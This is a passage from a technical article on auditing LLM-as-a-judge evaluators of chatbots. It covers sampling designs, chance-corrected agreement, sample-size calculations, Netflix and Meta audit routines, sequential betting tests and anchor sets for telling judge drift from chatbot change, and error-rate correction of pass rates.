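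| Ratings of the old and new chatbots | Margin for the new chatbot | Margin for all responses |
|---|---|---|
| 270 and 30 (proportional) | 16 points | 3.9 points |
| 150 and 150 (equal) | 7 points | 4.7 points |

Rating equal numbers of responses from the two chatbots more than halves the uncertainty about the new one and adds less than a point to the overall margin of error. But the raw agreement in the equal sample would be 79 per cent, which is too low because the new chatbot makes up half the sample but only a tenth of the traffic. To correct this, each rating gets a weight of $1/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the response was sampled. Each of the 150 ratings for the old chatbot then represents 600 responses, and each rating for the new one represents about 67. The weighted agreement is 86.2 per cent.

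The weights work only if the team gives every response some chance of selection and records the probabilities. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) describes a design of this kind for administrative texts, which groups them into strata by how three LLMs had voted. Disagreement between dialogue evaluators proves little by itself, but it would be useful for defining strata.

Neyman allocation is the classical rule for getting the most precise overall figure. It makes the number of ratings in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of the outcome within it. That standard deviation is unknown before the ratings arrive, so *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) approximates it from the judges' outputs. A poor approximation need not bias the result. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which discusses sampling the responses on which the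 evaluator seems least certain, notes that a bad measure of uncertainty wastes ratings but the weights still correct for it.

Stratifying modestly reduces the number of human reviews needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports a reduction of up to 12.9 per cent when the judge predicts people's ratings very well in one group and badly in another. The better reason to stratify is to learn how well the evaluator works on each chatbot.

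### Hiding the evaluator's score from raters

One appealing way to check the evaluator is to show raters its score and ask them to correct it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of a similar approach on 410 annotators, who labelled the themes in excerpts from community discussions. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and others saw none.

GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when its labels were compared with those of people who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 when the same labels were compared with those of people who had seen its suggestions. (F1 is 1 when two sets of labels match exactly, and it falls with both missing and extra labels.) The suggestions didn't save time, though annotators who saw them also had to answer a question about how helpful they were.

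Even expert annotators agree with a model more often when they can see its suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), their agreement rose from 43.9 to 71.5 per cent. An audit whose raters can see the evaluator's scores could show good agreement long after the evaluator has become unreliable. Raters should therefore see the whole conversation and the guidelines, but not the score, the evaluator's explanation or the name of the chatbot.

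*LongDS-Bench* (2026), which covers data analysis by AI agents, describes a blind audit of 450 answers. Human raters agreed with the LLM judge on 419 of them, or 93.11 per cent. Of the other 31, the judge accepted 22 that the raters considered wrong and rejected 9 that they considered right, so it was somewhat lenient.

### Comparing the evaluator with people

Whether 80 per cent agreement with human raters is good depends on how often the raters agree with one another. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends reporting agreement between experts before agreement between the judge and experts, so that readers can tell a hard task from a bad judge.

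The comparison can easily flatter the evaluator. Suppose five people rate each response, and any two of them have a correlation of 0.5. An LLM judge has a correlation of 0.6 with the average of the five, so it seems to do better than a person. But averaging removes much of the noise in individual ratings, which makes the average easier to match. If the raters' noise is independent and equally large, one person's correlation with the average of the other four is

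$$0.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{4}{1 + 3 \times 0.5}} \approx 0.63$$

The judge is therefore slightly worse than a person.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) sets a fair human baseline by comparing each rater's scores with the median of the other raters' scores. On three software engineering tasks, such as summarising code, the best judges from earlier studies all fell below this baseline overall.

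They also warn against drawing conclusions from the items that divided the raters. On contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat people at judging content, but a human rater put in the judge's place seemed to beat them too. Picking items because certain raters disagreed on them makes those raters look unreliable, so anyone outside the group looks better by comparison.

The choice of raters can matter more than the choice of judge. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one LLM judge with experts and crowd workers who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's ratings had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, depending on the quality being rated, and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'. Each crowd worker's ratings had a correlation of more than 0.6 with the average of the other crowd workers' ratings,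 so they were not answering at random.

Both groups had the same instructions, but the experts saw one another's scores before a second round. The cause of the difference between the groups is unknown. A team that changed its rating supplier between audits could therefore see agreement drop sharply even if the chatbots and evaluator stayed the same. Having both suppliers rate the same batch of responses would show whether the change of supplier was responsible.

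Small samples make these comparisons inconclusive. In *DialFork* (2026), chance-corrected agreement on one question about a dialogue was 0.71 between a judge and an annotator, and 0.59 between two annotators. With only 25 conversations, the 95 per cent interval for agreement between the annotators ran from 0.28 to 0.86, so the judge may have been better or worse than a person.

An evaluator can differ from people even on criteria where people largely agree with each other. For conversational voice agents, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that two safety measures were among those where LLM judges differed most from people, although people disagreed with each other more on other measures. The judges recorded far fewer safety events than people did. An average over all the criteria could hide this, so the audit should report agreement separately for each criterion.

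### Correcting agreement for chance

If 95 per cent of responses are acceptable, an evaluator that passes everything agrees with people 95 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the evaluator and the raters kept their overall pass rates but their verdicts were statistically independent. If the evaluator fails a share $a$ of the responses and the raters fail a share $b$, then $p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. For the evaluator that passes everything, $a$ is 0, so $p_e$ and $p_o$ both equal $1-b$ and kappa is 0.

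Two papers on other subjects show how much the correction can matter. In *DART* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with people on 82.5 per cent of cases. The two categories were about equally common, so $p_e$ was about 0.50 and kappa about 0.65 (the paper gives 0.66). In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026), an automatic classifier agreed with people on 82.8 per cent of cases, but most cases belonged to one category, so $p_e$ was 0.767 and kappa was only 0.262.

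Kappa also has a weakness as a way to track an evaluator over time, because it can change even when the evaluator's error rates stay the same. The table shows how kappa changes as chatbots improve, for an evaluator that always flags 80 per cent of bad responses and wrongly flags 10 per cent of good ones.

| Share of responses that are bad | Raw agreement | Kappa | Detection rate minus false alarm rate |
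|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 89% | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 2% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.70 |

A change in the share of bad responses can raise raw agreement and sharply lower kappa, even if the evaluator's error rates stay the same, so the detection and false alarm rates are worth reporting separately. If low-scoring responses are oversampled, kappa should be calculated with sampling weights, because oversampling also changes the share of bad responses. For scores from 1 to 5, weighted kappa treats a one-point difference as less serious than a four-point difference.

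### How many ratings one check needs

A team planning an audit has to decide how large a fall in agreement it wants to detect. Let $p_0$ be the usual agreement and $p_1$ the lower level that should raise an alarm. The approximate number of ratings, with one rating per response, is

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

For a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645, which limits false alarms to about one check in 20. For 80 per cent power, or an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to $p_1$, $z_\beta$ is 0.842. If agreement is normally 85 per cent, detecting a fall to 75 per cent takes about 91 ratings:

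$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.357 + 0.842 \times 0.433}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 91$$

The team would report a problem if the evaluator agreed with people on 71 or fewer of the 91 responses. Detecting a smaller fall, to 80 per cent agreement, takes about 342 ratings, because halving the drop to be detected roughly quadruples the number of ratings needed.

These are minimum figures. They apply to each chatbot checked separately, so checking three for a ten-point fall takes 273 ratings. They also hold only if the 85 per cent is exact. If it comes from an earlier audit of the same size as the new one, each audit needs about 197 ratings to detect a fall to 75 per cent, and about 714 to detect a fall to 80. Unequal weights increase the numbers further. All these figures are for one planned check, and repeating the test every week produces more false alarms.

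### A weekly audit at Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine of this kind at Netflix. The texts are one-line explanations of why a viewer might like a title, which are much simpler than conversations. An LLM judge checks each one against three essential criteria. If an explanation fails, the generator revises it up to three times, and the system drops it if it still fails.

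Every week, people rated about 300 explanations. The team divided the sample by whether the system had served the explanation unchanged, served it after revision or dropped it, and drew extra examples from newly added titles. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority verdict served as the reference. The team then scored the judge and each rater against that reference. For every measure, such as the share of bad explanations caught, the judge had to satisfy

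$$M(\text{judge}) \geq \text{mean}(M(\text{raters})) - 2\,\text{sd}(M(\text{raters}))$$

The judge stayed above this limit on every measure during a five-week trial, including on new titles, so the alarm never went off. That is mildly encouraging, but five weeks is a short time and the limit can be very loose. If three raters score 90, 88 and 86 per cent, the judge must score at least 84. If they score 95, 90 and 70, their average is only slightly lower, at 85, but the judge's minimum drops to 59. Kong and colleagues intend the limit to fall when the material is hard for people too, but it also falls when one rater is careless, and a standard deviation from so few people is unreliable. A fixed minimum alongside the moving one would help.

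The weekly reviews found problems that didn't show up in the agreement figures. Whether some explanations were acceptable depended on how confidently they made their claim. Others compared stand-up comedy specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultural settings. Others met every essential criterion but were confusing or oddly framed. A rater following the guidelines passes this last kind of explanation, and so does the judge, so the two count as agreeing. When such a pattern recurred, Netflix's experts revised the guidelines and retuned the judge to match. An audit form therefore needs a space where raters can report anything that bothers them, even if no criterion covers it.

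### Repeated audits of business agents at Meta

The second account, *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026), is closer to ordinary dialogue. It describes how Meta evaluates agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. The LLM judges assess whole conversations and, among other things, classify each failure as the agent's fault (a model-capability gap) or the result of information the business never supplied (a knowledge-coverage gap).

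A judge and a human reviewer first label each sampled conversation independently. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and experts can overrule them.

The team adds settled cases to reference sets that it keeps renewing. It uses these sets to test the human reviewers, sometimes by mixing known cases into their normal work. It keeps a separate fixed set for testing new versions of the judge. The blind first review protects against anchoring, but the escalation reviewer sees the judge's reasoning and could be swayed by it, so the later audit is important.

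Luo and Gao's main measure is the net detection rate (NDR), which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, as in the last column of the kappa table. If a share $p$ of conversations has a fault, the share that the judge reports will average

$$\text{false alarm rate} + \text{NDR} \times p$$

When faults rise from 10 to 20 per cent of conversations, the reported figure rises by 5.5 points if the NDR is 0.55 and doesn't change if the NDR is zero. The table shows the results of successive audits.

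| Audit | NDR for model-capability gaps | NDR for knowledge-coverage gaps |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Last reported | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| People assisted by the judge, last audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

At the first audit, the judges had been in production for more than a year. The measures for their individual components looked acceptable, but the judges were no better than chance at detecting the agent's own failures. A judge this poor can still agree with people very often. If 5 per cent of conversations have a fault and a judge flags 5 per cent at random, it agrees with people 90.5 per cent of the time. Luo and Gao also point out that reviewers can become less consistent with one another while their labels improve, for example when they stop passing nearly everything and start to notice real faults.

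An audit of single responses misses some of the most damaging faults. An agent may ask again for an order number the customer has already given, contradict an earlier promise, or fail to recognize that the customer keeps repeating a question. Each reply can look fine by itself, so a judge and a rater shown one reply at a time will agree that nothing is wrong.

The rise in NDR is good evidence that the system improved, but it doesn't show which part of the routine was responsible, because judges, guidelines, reviewers and samples all changed during the period. Luo and Gao also give no confidence intervals. A separate continuous record for one agent levelled off after about four and a half months, and the judge lost about two fifths of its earlier gain on knowledge-coverage gaps. Later, the human reviewers' labels stopped differing from the audit labels altogether. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers'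 accuracy from then on as unmeasurable rather than perfect, since audit labels that always match the reviewers' labels can't show how accurate the reviewers are.

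## Raising an alarm and finding out what changed

Repeating an audit raises the probability of at least one false alarm. If the chatbots, the evaluator and the raters all stay the same, testing fresh ratings every week at the 5 per cent level still has a probability of $1 - 0.95^{52}$, or 93 per cent, of producing at least one false alarm in a year.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Some teams add each week's ratings to the old ones and test the whole set again. False alarms still accumulate, but more slowly, because successive results are similar. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten such tests raise a 5 per cent false-alarm rate to nearly 20 per cent. A threshold of 1.07 per cent for each test brings the overall rate back to 5 per cent, but only if the team knows in advance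 that there will be ten tests, and testing continues for as long as an evaluator is in regular use.

Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, point out that anyone who tests after every observation indefinitely will eventually get a significant result by chance, and that the false-alarm rate can more than double within 10,000 observations. The rate rises because most of the first 10,000 ratings were not among the first 1,000, so a test on the larger set has an almost fresh chance of raising a false alarm, as does a test at 100,000.

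People check for significance before deciding whether to collect more data, even when they know better. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 56 per cent of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted doing so. The paper offers a kind of test that stays valid however often someone checks the results.

### Testing by betting

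The test tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that the evaluator has got worse. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes all of it on each new rating. If nothing has changed, the odds are fair and the wealth cannot grow on average. If the wealth becomes large, something has probably changed.

Suppose the evaluator normally agrees with people on 85 per cent of responses, and the team wants to notice a fall to 75 per cent. Each rating multiplies the wealth by the probability of that result at 75 per cent agreement, divided by its probability at 85 per cent. A disagreement multiplies it by 0.25/0.15, or 1.67, and an agreement by 0.75/0.85, or 0.88. If agreement is still 85 per cent, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

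$$0.15 \times \frac{0.25}{0.15} + 0.85 \times \frac{0.75}{0.85} = 1$$

| Rating | Evaluator and rater | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.00 |
| 1 | Agree | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | Disagree | 1.67 | 1.47 |
| 3 | Agree | 0.88 | 1.30 |
| 4 | Disagree | 1.67 | 2.16 |
| 5 | Disagree | 1.67 | 3.60 |

The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 20, which would take four more disagreements in a row. This threshold comes from Ville's inequality, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes as the basis of tests of this kind. If $W_t$ is the wealth after $t$ ratings and nothing has changed, then

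$$P(W_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha$$

With $\alpha$ at 5 per cent, the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 per cent. This is because if more than one gambler in 20 reached a wealth of 20 and stopped there, the gamblers' average wealth would be above 1, which is impossible at fair odds.

If agreement falls to 75 per cent at the start, this test raises the alarm after about 95 ratings on average. A single planned test needs 91 ratings for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the same fall, so checking after every rating requires few extra ratings.

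The size of the bet matters more. If agreement falls only to 80 per cent, a gambler who bets on 75 per cent needs more than 1,500 ratings to raise the alarm. Ramdas and colleagues describe how to remedy this by dividing the starting wealth among several bets. With half on 75 per cent and half on 80, the alarm takes about 115 ratings after a fall to 75 per cent and about 420 after a fall to 80.

A late change also takes more ratings to detect, because the gambler's wealth usually shrinks while agreement stays at 85 per cent. After 200 ratings at that level, it is typically about 0.003. If agreement then falls to 75 per cent, the gambler needs about 270 more ratings to reach 20.

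Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by continually starting new bets. In one version, the test resets its wealth to 1 before the next bet whenever it has fallen below 1. The guarantee then limits how often false alarms happen rather than the chance of ever having one. A threshold of 1,000 gives an average of at least 1,000 ratings between false alarms. With that threshold, the test would detect the fall to 75 per cent within about 210 ratings on average, however late the fall came. This guarantee is usually more sensible for an evaluator that will be in use for years.

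All these guarantees depend on an accurate starting figure. If agreement was always 80 per cent but the earlier audit measured 85 by chance, the wealth will grow and the alarm will eventually go off even though agreement hasn't changed. Testing for a fall below, say, 82 per cent allows for error in the earlier audit.

### The anchor set and the two alarms

After an alarm, a team still has to find out what changed. Teams often monitor the average score an LLM judge gives their chatbot, because new human ratings arrive slowly. If that average falls because the judge has become stricter, rolling back the chatbot would be a mistake.

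In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of old responses with stored human ratings, to tell whether the judge or the chatbot has changed. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores one anchor chosen at random. A new chatbot cannot affect these scores, so if they change systematically, the judge has changed.

Let $y$ be the judge's current score for an anchor and $h$ its stored human rating, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The rescaled gap between them is

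$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

and $q_0$ is the average of $g$ over all the anchors for the original judge. A bet that the judge has become stricter multiplies its wealth by $1 + \lambda(q_0 - g)$ at each check. A bet that it has become more lenient uses $1 + \lambda(g - q_0)$. The stake $\lambda$ may depend only on earlier checks, since choosing it after seeing the score would be like betting after the race.

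Suppose the original judge scored the anchors 0.04 above the human ratings on average, so that $q_0$ is 0.52. The current judge gives 0.50 to an anchor that people rated 0.75, which makes $g$ 0.375. With $\lambda$ at 1, this check multiplies the bet on a stricter judge by 1.145 and the bet on a more lenient judge by 0.855. One check is weak evidence that the judge has changed, because even an unchanged judge scores some anchors well below their human ratings.

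A second set of bets monitors the chatbot. A judge that takes little compute scores every response, and the main judge scores a sample. There is a separate bet for each combination of topic and rated quality, and these bets grow when the main judge's scores fall more than 0.05 below their usual level.

Dividing the responses in this way was necessary to detect a mild decline in one quality on one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected it, while the divided monitor did in about 70 per cent of runs when the main judge scored 30 per cent of responses. With 30 combinations and a 10 per cent false-alarm limit, the wealth from a bet must reach 300 instead of 10 to raise an alarm. But wealth grows exponentially after a change, so the wait is only about two and a half times as long.

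The two alarms lead to one of three verdicts:

- **No change:** neither alarm goes off.
- **The judge changed:** the anchor alarm goes off, either alone, before the chatbot alarm, or within a set number of responses after it. Yitao Li calls this number the guard window.
- **The chatbot changed:** the chatbot alarm goes off and the guard window passes without an anchor alarm.

The anchor alarm takes priority because a changed judge also distorts the chatbot's scores. If both the judge and the chatbot have changed, the team learns only that the judge changed, and it has to fix the judge before it can tell whether the chatbot changed too.

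### Two real changes to a judge

Yitao Li tested the method on 1,498 assistant responses from HelpSteer2, with human ratings of five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness, and on 1,498 summaries of Reddit posts. The main judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each run simulated a stream of 1,200 responses with a change after the 300th, and each condition had 60 runs.

In one experiment, replacing the main judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash changed scores only subtly. On HelpSteer2, average scores moved by between −0.008 and +0.072, depending on the quality being scored, and the two models gave identical scores to 63 to 83 per cent of responses. Detecting the change depended heavily on the amount of anchor checking.

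| Anchors | Anchor checks | Detected on HelpSteer2 | Detected on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20 responses | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | Every 8 responses | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | Every 5 responses | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

With 200 anchors, the HelpSteer2 alarm typically came 498 responses, or about 100 anchor checks, after the change. Another table in the paper gives a detection rate of 97 per cent for this set-up, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change and were therefore false.

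None of these runs ended with the verdict that the chatbot had changed, partly because the chatbot alarm responds only to falling scores and Gemini 3.5 Flash was more lenient overall.

The better test used a stricter prompt, which told Gemini 3.1 Pro to give the top score only to flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Average scores fell by up to 0.152 on HelpSteer2 and 0.230 on the summaries, enough to set off the chatbot alarm. The table shows how often the chatbot was wrongly judged to have changed, with 200 anchors and a check every five responses.

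| Guard window | Wrong verdicts on HelpSteer2 | Wrong verdicts on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 responses | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 responses | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 responses | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The abstract gives the last result as 240 out of 240 correct, but the paper's table has only 120 runs. A longer window makes a wrong verdict less likely, and its only drawback is the extra time. In half of these runs the chatbot had also got worse, and the paper still counts "the judge changed" as correct, so 53 of the 110 correct verdicts on HelpSteer2 with the longest window identified only one of two changes.

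Too few anchor checks can be worse than none, because they make a wrong verdict look reliable. In simulations on HelpSteer2 that lowered the judge's scores by 0.25, with a guard window of 50, the verdict was never wrong with 200 anchors and a check every five responses. With 50 anchors and a check every 20 responses, the method wrongly attributed 48 of 60 judge changes to the chatbot. The anchor alarm typically needed about 24 checks in the first set-up and 21 in the second, but this meant waiting 420 responses in the second instead of 120, and the chatbot alarm had usually gone off long before then.

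Yitao Li also ran a rolling z-test, which compares the latest anchor scores with the original average after every check. It raised false alarms in 75 per cent of HelpSteer2 streams where nothing had changed, even though each stream had only about 240 anchor checks. The betting test raised false alarms in 3 per cent. Page–Hinkley, a standard change detector whose threshold was set on separate unchanged streams, raised few false alarms but detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8 per cent of runs.

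These results are good evidence for choosing betting over repeated z-tests, but weaker evidence about how quickly a team would notice the next change to its own judge. The runs reuse two real changes and the same scored texts, and none of them tests how a judge scores whole conversations. Each change also came after only 60 anchor checks, so a monitor that had run for a year without an alarm might react more slowly unless it kept starting new bets. The chatbot alarm missed 17 of 60 real declines on HelpSteer2. The whole arrangement cost about 64 per cent as much as having the main judge score everything.

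### What anchor checks miss

The biggest limitation of anchors is that they detect only changes in the evaluator. The frozen evaluator that overrates the chicken recipe gives the old replies the same scores as before, so the anchor alarm doesn't go off. The chatbot alarm doesn't go off either, because scores have gone up, and Yitao Li's method would report no change. Anchors therefore can't replace audit samples.

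Anchor checks that follow only an average can also miss a change in the evaluator when its effects cancel out. Zhang and Yang found that Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of the research proposals in their study and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. Over all the proposals, the difference was only 0.11, small enough to be chance. Separate bets on good and bad anchors would detect this kind of change.

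Zhang and Yang suggest that a team run a fuller check before adopting a new judge, using about 200 calls on a varied set of anchors. The team first rejects the judge if more than half of its scores are the same or if good and bad items get similar scores. It then checks whether the ranking of the items differs between the old and new judges by more than it does when the same judge scores them twice. If so, the team has to rescore the items it wants to compare or keep the old judge. If only the general level of the scores has changed, the team can convert them.

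Scoring twice with the same version matters because judges are noisy. When Qwen 3.6 replaced Qwen 3.5 as the judge, 37 per cent of the proposals in the top 30 per cent changed, only about 12 percentage points more than when a single version scored the proposals again.

The anchors also have to resemble the responses that the evaluator now scores. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the shift towards strictness was 0.45 standard deviations on Zhang and Yang's anchors but 0.73 on the larger pool, so the anchors understated it. For Gemma, the anchors overstated the shift, at 0.30 compared with 0.11 on the pool. An anchor check can therefore detect that the evaluator changed but get the size of the change wrong.

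A new version of a judge model is not necessarily better or worse than the old one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax model, from M2 to M2.7, on existing sets of human judgements. When the releases judged pairs of answers, none of the nine comparisons between neighbouring releases found a significant difference in accuracy.

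The human ratings in an anchor set are useful mainly for answering this question. They aren't needed to detect a change. Because the ratings stay the same, the average gap moves only when the evaluator's scores do. A more sensitive check is to rescore all the anchors at once and compare each new score with the evaluator's earlier one. On HelpSteer2, the version change moved the average helpfulness score by 0.064. With 200 anchors, the standard error of this paired comparison would have been only about 0.01, assuming most of the differences were one step on the five-step scale.

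The software around the model may also have changed while the model stayed the same. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, two judges debated which of two answers was better, and the program recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a first verdict. It didn't record how often this happened, so nobody could tell how much of the result came from the debate. Luo and Gao note that changing the rules for combining several judges' verdicts can alter the reported result for the same conversations. Saving the raw output, the prompt and the version of every component lets a team look for such causes before it collects any ratings.

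### When the human standard changes

The stored ratings on the anchors can go out of date. Suppose the team updates its evaluator to match the new guideline on chatbots that claim to have cooked dinner. The evaluator now gives 2 to the friendly risotto reply that people once rated 5. The anchor alarm correctly reports a change in the evaluator, but it is the stored 5 that needs correcting. If the team changes the guideline but forgets to update the evaluator, the anchor alarm does not go off, even though the stored rating is out of date.

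Standards also change without a new guideline. Shankar and colleagues studied practitioners grading a model that extracted names from tweets. Some added criteria after meeting an unexpected kind of error, and others reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two participants began by failing any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later accepted outputs if most of the entities were proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

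Shankar and colleagues compare this with teachers who revise a marking scheme as they see more students' work. If people's criteria depend on the outputs they have seen, an old chatbot's reply may get a lower rating alongside fluent modern replies than it did alongside replies from its own time. The study is only indirect evidence for this, because its participants didn't rate the same outputs alongside better and worse ones.

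A direct way to check whether raters' standards have changed is to have current raters rate old responses again. Some essay-scoring programmes do this with papers from earlier years, so that stricter marking isn't mistaken for weaker students. For chatbots, raters should see the old responses mixed with new ones, with dates and earlier ratings hidden.

If the team re-rates only old responses that once got a 5, their average will fall even if the rating standard hasn't changed, because some of those 5s were lucky. A random sample of old responses avoids this. If the old and new ratings of the same response typically differ by about one point, around 90 responses give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 0.3-point shift in the average.

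The team can test whether surrounding responses affect the ratings by randomly dividing the old responses into two groups. Raters see the first group only with other old responses and the second group mixed with new ones. If the second group gets lower ratings, the raters are probably comparing chatbots with one another as well as applying the guidelines. In that case, a fair comparison between years needs responses from both years in the same batch.

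Ratings can shift even when people's idea of a good response hasn't changed, because the raters may be different people or the same people may be less careful. Luo and Gao report that human reviewers of one product at Meta were finding only 24 per cent of the conversations where the business hadn't supplied the necessary information. After an investigation, the figure rose to 81 per cent. Treating the earlier labels as a new human standard would have taught the evaluator to miss the same failures.

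Luo and Gao don't assume that either side is right when a judge and a reviewer disagree. Depending on the cause, the team corrects the label, revises the guideline or repairs the judge. Having experts rerate a few old responses under both the old and new guidelines helps the team decide which to do. If the experts still agree with the stored ratings under the old guideline, the problem is more likely to be the current raters.

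### Three checks to find the cause

Three comparisons together narrow down what has changed. The evaluator rescores old responses, people rerate the same responses, and both score a new audit sample. Rescoring comes first because it is quick and doesn't need human raters.

In the chicken recipe example, the evaluator's agreement with human ratings gets worse only on new responses, which suggests distribution shift. In the risotto example, people rate an old response differently than they did before. Nobody has updated the evaluator, so this suggests that the human standard has changed.

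In the table, "changed" means a larger difference than repeated scoring by the same evaluator or raters would produce. "Worse" means that agreement on new responses has fallen by more than a narrower range of response quality would explain. A result of "same" from 20 responses is weak evidence because a sample that small could easily miss a real change.

| Evaluator rescores old responses | People rerate old responses | Agreement on new responses | Most likely meaning |
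|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | As before | No sign of a problem; a change in average scores probably reflects the chatbots |
| Same | Same | Worse | Distribution shift: the evaluator misjudges the new responses |
| Changed | Same | As before | The evaluator changed but still works; its old and new scores are not directly comparable |
| Changed | Same | Worse | The evaluator change did the damage, unless the old version does just as badly on the new responses |
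| Same | Changed | As before | The human standard or the raters changed, but in a way that hardly affects the new responses |
| Same | Changed | Worse | The evaluator follows an old human standard, or the current raters are less reliable |
| Changed | Changed | As before | Both probably moved together, for example after a new guideline; the stored ratings are out of date |
| Changed | Changed | Worse | More than one cause; score the new responses with the old evaluator and have people rate them under the old guideline |

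## Correcting scores with a small human sample

When an evaluator misjudges a new chatbot, a few hundred human ratings may be enough to estimate the evaluator's error and remove it from the average score. These need to be ratings of the new chatbot's responses, because ratings of an older chatbot can make the estimate worse. The correction is useful if a team has to decide within days whether to release the chatbot, since retraining the evaluator usually takes longer and people can't rate every response.

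### How an old calibration reverses a comparison

Suppose that people and the evaluator both mark each response as good or bad. The evaluator accepts 90 per cent of good responses from an old chatbot and from a new one. It rejects 80 per cent of the old chatbot's bad responses but only 50 per cent of the new one's, which are better written. The table shows the resulting pass rates.

| Share of all responses | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
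|---|---|---|
| Good, according to people | 80% | 75% |
| Good and accepted by the evaluator | 72% | 67.5% |
| Bad but accepted by the evaluator | 4% | 12.5% |
| Evaluator's pass rate | 76% | 80% |

The new chatbot is 5 points worse, but the evaluator's pass rate for it is 4 points higher.

If the team knows how often the evaluator makes each kind of mistake, it can work backwards from the pass rate. Let $p$ be the true share of good responses and $q$ the share that the evaluator accepts. Sensitivity is the share of good responses that it accepts, and specificity is the share of bad responses that it rejects. The accepted responses are a mixture of good and bad ones:

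$$q = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Its denominator, Youden's $J$, is the same quantity as the net detection rate in Meta's audits.

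For the old chatbot, the correction gives (0.76 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70, or 80 per cent, which is right. If the team applies the same error rates to the new chatbot, it gets (0.80 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70, or 85.7 per cent. With the new chatbot's own error rates, it gets (0.80 + 0.50 − 1)/0.40, or 75 per cent. The old calibration therefore widens the new chatbot's false lead from 4 points to 5.7.

Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, derives the size of this error. If $p$ is the new chatbot's true share of good responses, the corrected figure is too high by

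$$\frac{p \times (\text{change in sensitivity}) + (1-p) \times (\text{change in false acceptance rate})}{J_{\text{old}}}$$

The false acceptance rate is 1 minus the specificity, and it rose by 0.30. The error in the corrected pass rate is 0.25 × 0.30/0.70, or 10.7 points, while the uncorrected pass rate was 5 points too high. The error is much larger with a poor evaluator, because the formula divides by $J$. If $J$ had been 0.2 for the old chatbot, the same changes would have caused an error of 37.5 points.

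Reusing old error rates is correct under one assumption, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) state in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The evaluator must be as likely to accept a good response in the new data as in the old, and the same must hold for bad responses. The share of good responses may change. Suppose 95 per cent of a new chatbot's responses were good, and the evaluator still accepted 90 per cent of good responses and rejected 80 per cent of bad ones. It would pass 86.5 per cent of all responses, and the old calibration would correctly convert this to 95 per cent.

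Lee and colleagues' experiments don't show whether the assumption holds for new chatbots. Their simulation of changing data keeps the error rates fixed. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, they calibrated the judge for each model on a random tenth of that model's own comparisons. The correction removed most of the bias, which is good evidence for the formula but little evidence of whether a calibration from one model works for another.

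### Prediction-powered inference

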